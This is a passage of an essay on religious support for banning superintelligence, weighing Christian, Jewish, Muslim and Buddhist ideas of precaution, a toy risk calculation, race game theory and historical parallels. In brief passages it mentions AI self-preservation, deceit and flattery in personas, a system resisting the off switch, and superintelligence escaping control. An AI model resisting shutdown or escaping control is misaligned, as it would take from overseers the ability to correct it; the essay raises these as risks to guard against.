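One of their demands is a ban on legal personhood for AI systems. A union might support the ban so that employers cannot blame a machine for dismissals, a consumer group so that there is always a company to sue, and an evangelical out of a belief that only human beings bear God's image. All three can agree on the text of a law without discussing Genesis, much as the drafters of the Universal Declaration agreed on rights without having to agree on the reasons for them.

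Their reasons would matter if circumstances changed. Suppose engineers built a machine that seemed able to suffer, and its makers had to insure it against any harm it caused. The consumer group might then drop its opposition, while the evangelical would keep his. Such a coalition can agree on a limit now and later split over when to lift it.

People can also agree on part of the reasoning. Hardin collects quotations in which Johnnie Moore and the historian Yuval Noah Harari both call superintelligence "completely unnecessary". Moore adds that it would be "immoral", while Harari fears for "the very operating system of human civilization". They can agree without accepting each other's full arguments because both think that controllable tools could provide the benefits.

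Tegmark, who helped to coordinate the Pro-Human declaration, told AFP that the breadth of the coalition was striking. It is striking, but the groups did not all arrive at the 34 principles independently. The number of signatories shows how many organisations found the principles acceptable, but is weaker evidence of which ones they would have proposed themselves.

### Six billion believers

Religious leaders often claim to speak for more people than any of these groups. Meredith Potter, director of the American Security Foundation, said the Athens summit of May 2026 aimed to galvanise the leaders of the world's six billion people of faith, according to Church News. That figure, like the similar one the Rome signers used, counts adherents and does not show what they think about superintelligence.

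Clergy have a better claim to be heard because they learn of harm early. British religious leaders met to discuss AI at an event hosted by Google, then wrote to the science minister shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Christian Today's *Christians join faith leaders in raising ethical concerns about artificial intelligence* reports their view that faith and civil-society groups are often the first to notice harms to particular communities. An imam who sees ten men from his mosque lose their jobs to the same software knows of a harm that a national poll may miss. But the signers also admitted to a lack of AI literacy, "especially among faith or belief communities". Their knowledge of what has happened in a congregation deserves more weight than their estimate of what its members would say about a machine that does not exist.

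The Athens participants were concerned with a more immediate question of representation, which was how AI models describe religions. Gerrit Gong, the Latter-day Saint apostle, introduced three studies by the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI, a group of researchers from Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities. The consortium reported systematic religious bias in current models. It has also built the AllFaith Benchmark, a set of tests with a leaderboard that ranks models by how well they reflect faith. Church News gives no model names, sample sizes or scores, so readers cannot tell from its account how large the bias is or whether some models avoid it.

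A fair test of this kind is hard to design. Gong's church says Latter-day Saints are Christians, and many evangelicals say they are not. If a student asks a model about this and it reports the disagreement, the answer might seem accurate to a historian and disrespectful to a Latter-day Saint. Gong said that portraying traditions accurately and respectfully does not privilege one faith over another, or belief over unbelief. Whether that is true depends a good deal on who grades the answers. The four universities have Baptist, Latter-day Saint, Catholic and Jewish roots. None is Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist, although those religions account for well over half of the six billion.

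Gong told the summit that neither "profit-motivated technology companies nor politically motivated governments" can be left to determine society's moral compass for AI. His objection is close to Leo's in paragraph 107, and it also applies to the consortium. If developers trained their models to score well on its leaderboard, a few academics would choose what millions of people read about God. The consortium could reduce the problem by adding non-believers and members from other traditions, and by publishing the questions on which its markers disagree.

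Gong also proposed five principles for designing AI personas, the characters that assistants present to their users. He said designers should protect human moral agency, give the persona balanced and altruistic values, be open about how it works, preserve people's ability to pause before a decision, and reduce tendencies such as deceit, flattery and self-preservation. Self-preservation is relevant to superintelligence because a system that tried to preserve itself might resist the off switch that most Americans want. But his principles only cover how AI is designed, so a company that met all five could continue building it.

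The leaders could ask their members whether they want more than this. Southern Baptist delegates already vote on resolutions, and Catholic dioceses collected opinions from parishes for the synod that Pope Francis opened in 2021. A similar consultation on superintelligence would probably reach many people who have never heard that anyone is trying to build it.

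## The duty to prevent harm in advance

Bishops and rabbis could learn what their members want by consulting them, but they couldn't learn whether a superintelligent machine would harm those members. Nobody knows that yet, and Leo XIV gives part of the reason in paragraph 98 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. He describes AI systems as "cultivated" more than built, and writes that their makers understand them only in part. Engineers choose a model's data, structure and training goal, but they don't choose the billions of numbers that training sets, and they learn what the model can do by trying it out. The astrophysicist Daniel Holz said in July 2026 that AI is "developing faster than humans can comprehend", according to the Arms Control Association.

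Not knowing how something works is, by itself, a poor reason to give it up. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works. This was fairly safe because a bad reaction harmed one patient at a time, and doctors could see it and stop the treatment. If a superintelligence escaped control, people might have no chance to correct the mistake. When neither its builders nor their critics can say how likely that is, somebody has to decide which side must produce the evidence. Christian, Jewish, Muslim and Buddhist teachers worked on this problem long before computers existed, using examples such as roofs, dogs and wells.

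### Foresight and due care in Aquinas

Thomas Aquinas defined prudence as right reason about things to be done. Two of the eight parts he gave it concern the future. Foresight directs present acts towards a distant end, and caution guards against evils that are mixed with good. He also counted hasty deliberation as a sin against prudence.

Aquinas wrote that reason can grasp the evils that happen often, so people can avoid them or reduce the damage. Rare accidents, he wrote, are infinite in number, so nobody can take precautions against each of them, though a prudent person prepares to suffer less when one comes. A disaster caused by superintelligence fits neither description. It has never happened, but it would hardly be unforeseen, because researchers have described in some detail how it could happen. Aquinas gives a laboratory good reason to investigate before it acts, but does not specify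 how much evidence is enough.

He is more definite about accidental killing, and holds that a man who kills someone by accident while doing something lawful is guilty of homicide only if he failed to take due care. By this standard, a laboratory that ignored its own staff's warnings could not excuse itself by pointing to its good intentions.

Pope Francis went further in *Laudato Si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment. In paragraph 186 he wrote that if objective information suggests a project may cause serious and irreversible damage, people should halt or modify it even without indisputable proof. In such cases, he wrote, "the burden of proof is effectively reversed". A Catholic could reasonably apply this to superintelligence, but that would be an inference, because Francis was discussing damage to the environment and the people who live in it.

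### A parapet for the roof and a chain for the dog

Deuteronomy 22:8 requires anyone who builds a new house to put a parapet round the roof, so that nobody falls off and brings bloodguilt on the house. Roofs in ancient Israel were flat, and people used them. In *Parapets and Public Safety*, the American rabbi Daniel Nevins (2017) shows how later rabbis widened the rule. According to the Sifre, an early commentary on Deuteronomy, the verse contains two commandments, to build the parapet and not to bring bloodguilt on the house. In the Talmud, Rabbi Natan derives from it that nobody should keep a vicious dog or a shaky ladder at home. Maimonides, the twelfth-century codifier, extended the duty to every hazard that endangers life.

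The Sifre also records the opinion that the owner must build the parapet when the house is new, rather than wait for someone to fall. The timing makes this a good model for a limit set before development, but the verse assumes the house will be built and sets a requirement for its design.

Rabbi Natan's example of the dog is closer to a prohibition. The Mishnah forbids anyone to keep a dog except on a chain, so a person without a chain may not keep one. If superintelligence resembles a roof, the laboratory may build it with the known safeguards. If it resembles a dog that no existing chain can hold, the laboratory has to wait for a better chain, which is roughly what the Joint Statement requires with its conditions of safety and control. The Talmud let people in a border town release their dogs at night, and countries racing to build AI would no doubt want a similar exception.

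Both comparisons are inferences. Nevins was already studying the morality of machines when he wrote about parapets, but he applied the verse to his seminary's building site.

Jewish law does not require people to remove all risk. Aish, an Orthodox educational organisation, explains that people may take small risks that the rest of society accepts without undue concern, such as driving with a seatbelt on. Judging by the polls, society does not yet accept the risk of superintelligence in this way. But people can also get used to a large danger. In 1964 Rabbi Moshe Feinstein, a leading American authority, declined to forbid smoking, partly because so many people smoked.

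### What rabbis have permitted

Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026) notes that Judaism has no central leader. No rabbi can therefore settle the matter for the whole religion. Sara Wolkenfeld, the chief learning officer of Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, told Jewish Insider that "it's not clear whose job it is to think about this".

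In June 2019, Conservative Judaism's law committee voted 18 to 0 for *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (Nevins, 2019), a responsum, or rabbi's written answer to a legal question. Nevins permits autonomous systems in transport, medicine and war as long as humans supervise them and authorise lethal actions. Under his draft rules, a driverless car should first try to avoid endangering anyone, then accept damage to property to spare people, and protect its own passengers if somebody is bound to die. He opposes weapons that pick out human targets but accepts defences that attack missiles or malware.

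Nevins also writes that humans should decide in life-or-death situations, unless the delay in consulting them would itself endanger life. He reports a colleague's argument that if autonomous systems came to act more morally than people, using them might become a duty. None of his three rulings forbids building a more powerful machine.

The sternest opposition has come from Haredi, or strictly Orthodox, leaders. *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* (Keene) describes a meeting in Lakewood, New Jersey, on 4 January 2026, where the heads of more than a dozen yeshivas and the elders of four Hasidic dynasties planned a communal fast against AI. They feared that people used to flattering chatbots would lose the ability to handle friction at home, and that students would skip the toil that makes Torah study holy. They wanted to keep AI out of their own homes and schools,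 but did not ask companies to stop developing it. Efrem Goldberg, an Orthodox rabbi, is much friendlier to AI. His *The Pope, the President, and the Jewish View of AI* (2026) recommends "careful embrace" within clear guardrails. The Jewish signers of the Joint Statement therefore asked for more than any of these rabbis did.

The tradition also has a story about building something too powerful. In The Jewish Press's retelling, Rabbi Elijah of Chelm made a golem, an artificial man, that kept growing until he feared it would consume the world. He destroyed it but was injured and disfigured in the attempt. In The Times of Israel's *The Illusion of Algor-Ethics* (2026), a participant in the Israeli Chief Rabbinate's discussions with the Vatican recalls opening an address there with the better-known golem of Prague. Elijah could have stopped safely on the first day, so his story illustrates well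 why someone might want an early limit. It is not a ruling, though, and when Elijah's descendant Zvi Ashkenazi wrote a responsum about such creatures, he asked whether one could count towards the ten people needed for public prayer, and decided that it could not.

### Harm and the means to harm in Islamic law

Muslim jurists built a set of legal maxims on a saying of Muhammad that forbids both harming and returning harm for harm. The Ottoman civil code of the 1870s includes several of them, including one that puts preventing harm before gaining benefits and another that requires people to accept a private harm to prevent a public one. A company that lost money because it had to wait would be suffering a private harm, so both maxims favour caution. But the same code holds that doubt does not displace certainty, and most jurists treat ordinary things as permitted until there is evidence against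 them, so suspicion alone would not be enough to forbid a machine.

The doctrine of blocking the means deals with lawful acts that lead to unlawful results. Jurists of the Maliki and Hanbali schools use it widely, while Shafi'is are more reluctant. The Egyptian Maliki jurist al-Qarafi (d. 1285) sorted such acts by how reliably they lead to harm. Digging a well in a public road is forbidden because people will fall in, but planting vines is allowed even though some of the grapes will become wine. The schools disagree about cases between these two, including certain credit sales that may disguise a loan at interest.

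Applied to AI, the doctrine would forbid superintelligence if it resembled the well and permit it if it resembled the vine. This application is an inference, and it does not settle the main dispute, because people who agree about wells and vines can still disagree about how likely superintelligence is to cause a disaster.

Muslim jurists ruled on AI in May 2025, at a Doha session of the council of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, which advises the 57-member Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) declares that the default ruling on developing and using AI is "permissibility", but attaches six conditions. The purpose, funding and outcomes must be lawful; the technology must bring benefit and prevent harm; it must not insult religions; it must protect information and rights; it must not threaten security; and its use must be honest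 and transparent. The resolution cites neither the maxims nor the blocking of means, though the second condition resembles the maxims.

The jurists did not conclude that a laboratory fails the condition about security if it cannot rule out a catastrophe. A strict reader might argue that it does, but the same reading would forbid most chemical plants. The jurists also recommended a study on whether AI could have legal personality, a question that *Fraternity in the Age of AI* had answered with a firm no. Their resolution refers to a charter that, according to ICESCO's *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026), 53 Muslim countries approved in March 2025.

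### Looking before sitting down

Buddhists undertake not to kill. Right intention, the second part of the Buddha's eightfold path, also includes the resolve not to harm. A company that wanted only to cure malaria would seem to meet this standard, but one that wanted mainly to beat a rival would not, because Buddhists regard greed as a root of harmful action.

The Buddha expected people to check whether their acts would cause harm, as well as to have good motives. In a discourse in the Pali canon, the scriptures of the Theravada school, he tells his son Rahula to examine every act before, during and after doing it. If Rahula sees beforehand that an act would hurt himself or others, he must not begin it, and if he sees this halfway through, he must stop. The monastic code includes the case of a monk who killed a small boy by sitting on a chair without noticing him under a cloth. The Buddha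 did not treat the monk as a murderer, because the monk had not meant to kill, but he made it an offence to sit down without looking first.

This second teaching resembles Aquinas's due care and is probably more useful to an engineer than the general ideal of non-harm. It requires the person about to act to check for harm first. Applying it to AI development is again an inference. The Rome Call, which Buddhist leaders signed in Hiroshima, concerns ethical design and permits AI.

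### Who has to prove what

Environmental lawyers call their version of this duty the precautionary principle. Governments adopted a mild form in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), a paper on genetically modified organisms, defends a stricter form. Under this form, if an action has a suspected risk of severe harm to everyone's health or environment, nobody should take it without "scientific near-certainty about its safety", and the people who propose it must supply the proof.

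A source sheet on Sefaria that calls for caution in using chemicals connects this principle with the Jewish duty to save life and with warnings against tampering too much with creation. The religious authorities are generally less strict than the 2014 paper, because they expect more than suspicion before the builder's duty begins. Francis asked for objective information, al-Qarafi disregarded rare harms, and the rabbis required a parapet where someone could reasonably be expected to use the roof.

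Critics first have to show that the danger is credible and serious. Once they have, developers have to show that their safeguards are adequate. For superintelligence, the critics have probably met their burden. The developers who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were warning about their own work, and people rarely invent such faults in their own products. Their warning does not measure the risk, but it is enough to require a laboratory to show that its safeguards are adequate before it proceeds.

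The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein distrusts precaution as an approach. Ethics Unwrapped, a programme at the University of Texas, reports his view that it appeals to people who assume that natural things are safe and who give losses more weight than gains. They would notice a death that a machine caused but overlook a cure that nobody discovered. He has also argued that a strict precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk.

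The OECD avoids this difficulty by treating the principle as a way to manage new technologies through experiments and gradual expansion. It was discussing energy, where the failure of a small trial usually does little damage. The same method would suit weaker AI systems, but it would not protect anyone at a step where the first failure might leave no chance to try again.

### A toy example of waiting

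Sunstein's objection suggests weighing the risks on both sides. The numbers in this example are all invented. A laboratory could build a superintelligence today, with a probability *p* that it kills everyone. If the laboratory waits *n* years while researchers study safety, the probability falls to *q*. The disaster would kill *L* people. Each year of delay costs *c* lives, which the machine's medicines would have saved. Waiting is better when the deaths it can be expected to prevent outnumber those it causes:

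(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *n* × *c*

With *L* at 8 billion and a wait of ten years, four cases come out as follows.

| Risk now (*p*) | Risk after waiting (*q*) | Lives lost per year of delay (*c*) | Expected deaths prevented | Deaths from delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 500,000 | 80 million | 5 million | Wait |
| 2% | 1% | 10 million | 80 million | 100 million | Build now |
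| 2% | 1.95% | 500,000 | 4 million | 5 million | Build now |
| 10% | 5% | 10 million | 400 million | 100 million | Wait |

The third case shows that waiting is worth little if nobody uses the time. If researchers learned nothing about safety during a moratorium, *q* would still equal *p*, and every year of delay would be a loss. The example also assumes that no rival builds the machine in the meantime.

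The laboratory can also decide each year whether to wait another. Suppose the risk starts at 2 percent and research removes a tenth of what remains each year. The first year of waiting prevents 16 million expected deaths and the second prevents 14.4 million. The laboratory should wait five years if each year of delay causes 10 million deaths, or 33 years if it causes half a million. Under this rule, a laboratory that waited five years would then go ahead with a machine that still had about a 1.2 percent chance, or one in 85, of killing everybody.

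### What the sum leaves out

Many religious people would refuse at that point, and some would say certain acts are wrong whatever the total. Nevins's responsum includes a Talmudic case in which a local ruler orders a man to kill someone or be killed. Rava tells him to let himself be killed, because nobody can say his blood is redder than the other man's. St Paul rejects doing evil so that good may come. The Ottoman code includes the maxim that people may not remove one harm by inflicting a similar one.

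Under these rules, the traditions forbid the laboratory to shorten the delay by killing a thousand prisoners in medical experiments, even if the experiments would save more lives than they took. In the case where delay causes 10 million deaths a year, shortening it by even one day would save about 27,000 people. The traditions also forbid someone who fears superintelligence to murder its engineers, even if he calculates that this would save billions of lives.

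It is less clear that they forbid building the machine. An engineer who accepts a 1.2 percent risk does not intend anyone's death, and religious authorities have long let people build ships and mines that were likely to kill somebody. They judge such risks by prudence and due care, which involve weighing harms against benefits. Jewish law also considers how many lives can be saved when nobody has to commit murder. In one case, two travellers in the desert have only enough water to get one of them to safety. Ben Petora thought that both should drink and die rather than have one watch the other's death, but Rabbi Akiva ruled that the owner of the water may drink it and live.

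A believer can still weigh deaths caused by AI differently from deaths that occur because AI was delayed. Builders whose machine killed people would have caused those deaths, whereas legislators who made patients wait for treatment would have failed to prevent deaths from disease. Most religious moralists consider causing deaths worse than failing to prevent them, which favours waiting, though Leviticus forbids standing by while a neighbour bleeds.

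The religious authorities would also be less cautious than the calculation about very small probabilities. If *L* included everyone who might ever be born, even a minute reduction in risk would justify centuries of delay. But Aquinas did not expect people to take precautions against every rare accident, and al-Qarafi let them plant vines even though the grapes might be made into wine.

### Patients who cannot wait

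Someone with pancreatic cancer may not have ten years to wait. Jewish law gives this objection to delay great force, because saving life overrides almost every other commandment. Exploring Judaism's *Halakha and the Assessment of Risk* explains that even an uncertain danger to life is enough, so parents may call a doctor on the Sabbath for a child with croup, although the attack will most likely pass. Another objection to delay is that technology can serve a religious purpose. Navon, in *A Jewish Theological Perspective on Technology (Orthodox)*, presents it as part of completing God's creation, provided that ethics guides it.

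Rabbis have argued for more than two centuries about how far this duty extends to future patients. In the eighteenth century, someone asked Rabbi Yechezkel Landau of Prague whether doctors could dissect a dead man to learn how to treat others. In a response translated on Sefaria, he said no, because no patient was waiting for the knowledge and the small chance that one would appear did not override the prohibition.

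Yeshivat Har Etzion, an Israeli Talmudic college, points out a weakness in his reasoning. It would be foolish to prepare surgical instruments every Sabbath in case someone fell ill, but some medical student will certainly meet a patient with the dead man's disease. The Chazon Ish, a twentieth-century authority, proposed a better test, based on how common the danger is. In a passage translated in Sefaria's *End-of-Life in Halakha #7*, he compares a spreading disease to an enemy besieging a border town, so people may act before the first local victim appears. But in peacetime they may not make weapons on the Sabbath just because a war might come one day.

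By the Chazon Ish's test, cancer and malaria count as present dangers, so a defender of the ban cannot dismiss their victims as hypothetical. His ruling concerned corpses, but extending it to these diseases is fair. However, *c* should include only the lives that superintelligence alone could save. A program that reads X-rays or proposes new antibiotics does not outperform people at most cognitive tasks, and the declarations leave laboratories free to build it. The ban would therefore lead to far fewer deaths than stopping AI medicine altogether. The number is probably not zero, and religious leaders who support the ban should admit that some people may die because of it.

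### Proof that may never come

Requiring builders to prove that a superintelligence can never do harm would amount to a permanent ban, because they could not prove it, just as no maker of a car or drug could prove it of their product. The 2014 paper's demand for near-certainty comes close to requiring such proof.

Older religious standards are more practical. Aquinas thought judges should be content with probable certainty, the kind that is right in most cases, because human affairs do not allow strict proof. Jewish law requires a parapet ten handbreadths high. A determined person can still climb over it, but an owner who has built it has done his duty, and a neighbour can measure it to check. Nevins notes that New York City's building code similarly requires 42 inches. The declarations contain no equivalent figure for laboratories, and until one exists, developers can fairly complain that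 they do not know what would satisfy the critics.

Scientists have met such a demand before. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to some experiments that combined the genes of different organisms. In February 1975, at Asilomar in California, they agreed that most of the work could resume under graded precautions, including the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. In *The Power and Danger of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Marcus recalls attending a talk at MIT about Asilomar where a third of the audience came from the AI laboratory. The conference came near the end of the halt, although he remembers it as the start. The pause worked partly because biologists could say what a safe bacterium was, while AI researchers do not yet have such a clear target.

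A technology that passes a safety test may still cause harm. Before the first atomic explosion in 1945, physicists calculated whether it could ignite the atmosphere and correctly concluded that it would not. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly nevertheless regards those years as humanity's lost chance to avoid "living in a permanent dynamic of fear". Its members were evidently thinking of what governments would do with a working bomb.

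If researchers tried for decades and still had no good evidence that the machine would not kill everyone, the ban would remain in place. That would be reasonable, since the reason would be the machine itself rather than the wording of the ban. It would be unreasonable only if critics raised the standard each time a laboratory came close to meeting it.

### When caution pays

Established companies may welcome strict rules because they can afford to comply and their smaller rivals cannot. Marcus, writing around 2023, thought it was no coincidence that the companies most dependent on the new models began talking about existential danger just as the press was discovering the models' weaknesses. Frightening claims made the products sound powerful. He strongly doubted that AI would take over the world, partly because he thought ChatGPT was much less capable than its developers claimed, though later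 systems have weakened that part of his case.

Marcus's example from Jewish law shows how the problem arises. Medieval rabbinic courts could forbid a second kosher butcher to settle in a town that could support only one. Marcus cites the rule as a reason to protect lorry drivers from a sudden influx of robots. The rule protected the first butcher's living but also gave him a monopoly, and Marcus acknowledges that the rabbis knew this was a problem.

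Unlike the butcher's privilege, a ban on superintelligence applies first to the leading companies. They would have to give up the product they hope will justify their spending, while a small firm making diagnostic software would lose nothing. Licences are more likely to favour large companies, especially if getting one requires tests that cost millions. A government could pay for the tests, or charge according to a company's size.

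The objection is most serious when it concerns who judges the evidence. Marcus, who admits that researchers like him have a conflict of interest, proposes compulsory evaluation by technologists together with informed outsiders. Jewish law is of limited help in assigning blame if they are wrong. The Center for Modern Torah Leadership, an Orthodox institute, has compared the makers of autonomous machines to corporations and concluded that Judaism does not yet have adequate frameworks for individual responsibility within corporations. The duty to build a parapet falls on the owner of the house, but thousands of people may work on a single AI model, and each can assume that someone else is responsible for making it safe.

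## Whether a moral limit can hold when companies and states compete

Companies can also excuse themselves by pointing to one another. If one laboratory stops building superintelligence and its rivals carry on, one of them will build it instead. A director who believes this will see a moral limit as a way of losing to them. She may add that her laboratory is more careful than the others. If her machine would have a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster and her nearest rival's a 10 percent chance, her withdrawal would double the risk to everybody.

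A laboratory head who says it is pointless to stop because rivals will continue overlooks the time that stopping would gain. If her laboratory is a year ahead, researchers could use the extra year to work on safety. She also assumes that people may do something wrong because others will do it anyway. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered work on chemical weapons and knows that a keener chemist will take the job if he refuses. Williams thought it mattered that George himself would be making the weapons, whatever the overall consequences. An engineer could resign from an AI laboratory for the same reason. But the signers of the 2025 declarations wanted superintelligence not to exist until their conditions were met. A refusal like George's would not achieve that, because someone else would do the work, so their limit has to hold for rivals too.

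### A game for two builders

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, must each decide whether to stop or build without knowing what the other will do. The invented numbers below show how much they value each outcome, with A's number first.

| | B stops | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stops, A gets 4 by building and 3 by stopping. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by stopping. Building is better for A either way, and B is in the same position, so both build and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by stopping. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not help, because a laboratory certain that its rival would stop would still gain by building.

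These numbers do not include the danger. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the machine kills everyone, whoever builds it, and that both laboratories value that outcome at −16. Building alone is then worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 16, which is 2. The values of the other outcomes change in the same way, except that the value if both stop stays the same because there is no risk.

| | B stops | B builds |
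|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | −1.6, 2 |
| **A builds** | 2, −1.6 | −0.7, −0.7 |

Now A does better by stopping if B stops. If B builds, A still does better by building. This game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if none of them runs off after a hare. Each laboratory's best choice depends on how far it trusts the other. If the risk of disaster is *r*, A should stop when it thinks the chance that B will stop is greater than

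(1 − *r*) ÷ 19*r*

With a risk of 10 percent, A needs to be about 47 percent sure that B will not build before it holds back itself. With a risk of 6 percent it needs to be 82 percent sure, and at 5 percent or below no amount of trust is enough. The more dangerous the builders think the machine is, the less they need to trust each other. But a single builder who doubts the danger can lead both to build. If A puts the risk at 10 percent and B puts it at 2 percent, B will build regardless of what A does, and A, knowing this, will build too.

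A penalty can give laboratories a reason to stop even without fear or trust. In the first game, a fine of more than 1 for building would make stopping the better choice for each laboratory, whatever its rival did. Without a penalty, a limit is harder to keep when more laboratories are involved. If ten laboratories decide independently and each is 90 percent likely to stop, the chance that they all stop is about 35 percent.

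### What "disarming" AI would change

In paragraph 110 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV calls for AI to be "disarmed", or freed from a logic of competition. In terms of the game, he wants builders to care less about winning. If both laboratories valued building alone at 2.5 instead of 4, the first game would become a stag hunt even if the machine were perfectly safe. Each laboratory would then prefer to stop if it trusted the other to stop too.

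The Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) reports that Leo explained the word at the encyclical's launch by comparing AI with nuclear energy. He said that great technical power needs "adequate moral discernment and public control". Washington and Moscow cut their nuclear arsenals by signing treaties that let each side count the other's missiles, not by losing interest in winning. In paragraph 110, Leo does not explain how a laboratory would find out whether its rival had disarmed, or what would happen to one that cheated. A company that followed his advice while its rivals did not could end up with the worst result in either game.

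Inspectors would find AI harder to check than missiles, because a forbidden training run looks much like a permitted one from outside the building. However, governments could track the specialised chips and electricity that the largest runs need, since these runs use huge amounts of both and few companies can make the chips.

Leo came closer to supplying what was missing on 30 October 2026, when he called for "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability", as quoted by the Associated Press. Independent overseers could do the checking if every country let them in. He also asked for remedies for any harm, but no remedy can help after a disaster that nobody survives. Aleteia's *Armes autonomes, droit des robots* (2026) quotes him admitting in the same speech that people know which direction to take but are not yet doing enough.

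Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wanted both American leadership and restraint when they wrote to President Trump in 2025. A lead can make restraint easier, since a country that is two years ahead can spend one of those years on safety. But when Americans announce that they must win, Chinese laboratories have less reason to believe that America would stop. Moore and Rodriguez wanted restraint only for machines that nobody can control, but foreigners would need a way to tell whether an American company was building one.

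*Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*, from the partisan newsletter Letters from Leo, reports that Peter Thiel told an audience in June 2026 that the Pope was "working for the Chinese Communists". It offers no evidence that the charge is true. The worry behind the charge is serious, because persuading only one side to stop does help the other. But Pope Leo has addressed his appeal to every government and company.

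### Gene splicing

American religious leaders had called for controls on a new technology before. On 20 June 1980, four days after the Supreme Court allowed a patent on a living bacterium, the general secretaries of the National Council of Churches, the Synagogue Council of America and the United States Catholic Conference warned of "a new era of fundamental danger" from genetic engineering. They pointed out that a government can ban a harmful chemical but may be unable to "recall" a living thing that reproduces. They wanted President Carter to let a broad range of people advise the government, Congress to revise the patent laws, and governments to agree on international guidelines, but they did not ask for a ban.

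The religious leaders had some influence, which is unusually easy to show. *Splicing Life* (1982), by the President's Commission for the Study of Ethical Problems in Medicine, opens with a letter from its chairman, Morris Abram, saying that the religious leaders had prompted the study, though the President's science adviser had also urged it. The commissioners agreed that no agency had been in charge of genetic engineering. But they thought public fears about remaking human beings were exaggerated and found no reason to abandon the research.

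They also objected that if the United States tried to stop, "researchers and investment capital would probably shift to other countries". They preferred to let the work continue under American regulators and a free press, and recommended a permanent oversight body. One proposed version would have had 11 to 15 members, most of them not scientists.

The government did not create that commission, but the National Institutes of Health's existing committee on gene splicing formed a group to review proposals for human gene therapy. In 1985 the committee announced that it would not, for the present, consider any proposal to alter the human germline, meaning the eggs, sperm and early embryos through which people pass on their genes. The religious leaders deserve credit for the study and, indirectly, some credit for the review. They did not stop patents on living things, which the courts still allow.

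In June 1983 a larger group asked Congress to ban germline engineering altogether. They were seeking a limit in advance, since nobody could yet do it in humans. The signers included the conservative preacher Jerry Falwell and Jim Wallis of the left-leaning magazine *Sojourners*, according to Christianity Today's *Diverse Christian Leaders Unite against Genetic Engineering* (1983). Time's *Clergymen warn about the implications of genetic engineering* adds 23 Catholic bishops and the Jewish leader Albert Vorspan. Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner from outside the churches who ran the Foundation on Economic Trends, wrote the text. Outside campaigners also had a large part in some of the AI declarations.

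The Washington Post's *Clergymen Ask Ban on Efforts To Alter Genes* (1983) reported that the signers wanted to prohibit all human gene engineering, including cures for disease. Christianity Today's narrower account is probably right, because the passage the Post quotes concerns "the gene pool for all future generations", and altering a sick child's blood cells does not change that pool.

Congress did not pass the ban, but the limit has mostly held. European states wrote a ban into a convention in 1997. Since 2015 Congress has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would use altered embryos. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sent him to prison, although anyone who accepted the competition objection would have expected China to exploit his lead.

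The clergy of 1983 deserve little credit for this. The American rule came 32 years later, after scientists had invented much better editing tools and a Chinese team had tried them on human embryos. Researchers were also cautious because the tools made mistakes. Germline editing is easier to limit than AI, because parents can usually avoid passing on a genetic disease by having doctors test their embryos. A country also gains very little by editing embryos first, whereas many people expect the first country with superintelligence to gain a great deal.

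### The bishops and nuclear deterrence

In the nuclear arms race, each side had much more to lose by stopping alone. On 3 May 1983 the Catholic bishops of the United States voted 238 to 9 for a pastoral letter, *The Challenge of Peace*. They saw no situation that could justify starting a nuclear war, however limited. They accepted keeping nuclear weapons for deterrence only under strict conditions, as a step towards disarmament. They called for "bilateral, verifiable" agreements to halt the testing, production and deployment of new weapons, rather than asking America to disarm alone.

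The words "bilateral" and "verifiable" directly address the stag hunt. An agreement is bilateral if each side stops only when the other does, and verifiable if each can check that the other has stopped. The bishops had a model to follow because their country had been negotiating about missiles for more than a decade. Paragraph 110 of the encyclical includes no equivalent conditions.

The House of Representatives passed a resolution for a mutual and verifiable nuclear freeze on 4 May, the day after the bishops voted. Members had been debating the resolution since March, and a mass movement had been campaigning for a freeze for about three years, so the timing alone is not good evidence that the bishops swayed the vote. Later the same month, the House voted to fund the new MX missile.

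There is better evidence that the bishops influenced Catholics. Andrew Greeley, a priest and sociologist, compared national surveys from 1983 and 1984. The share of Catholics who thought the country spent too much on defence rose from about a third to more than half, while Protestant opinion hardly changed. Both groups had read the same news, so the bishops' letter is a likely cause, although surveys a year apart cannot show how long the change lasted. The White House also took the letter seriously. While the bishops were still drafting it, President Reagan's national security adviser, William Clark, wrote to them defending the administration's policy.

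In 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy all their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles and to admit each other's inspectors. Historians usually attribute this to Gorbachev's need to escape an expensive arms race and Reagan's own hatred of nuclear weapons. The bishops may have helped to make arms control respectable among voters, but it is hard to show more than that. The United States has never ruled out using nuclear weapons first, although the bishops had condemned first use more clearly than anything else. In 2017 Pope Francis condemned even the possession of nuclear weapons, so the Church's conditional acceptance of deterrence did not last.

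### What Microsoft, IBM and Cisco promised

AI companies have promised religious leaders far less than Reagan and Gorbachev promised each other. Microsoft and IBM signed the Rome Call in February 2020, and Cisco signed in April 2024. They endorsed six principles: transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security with privacy. They also accepted a "duty of explanation" for algorithmic decisions and agreed that governments should encourage new regulation of riskier technologies such as facial recognition. They did not promise to refrain from building anything, and the Call provides for no inspections or penalties.

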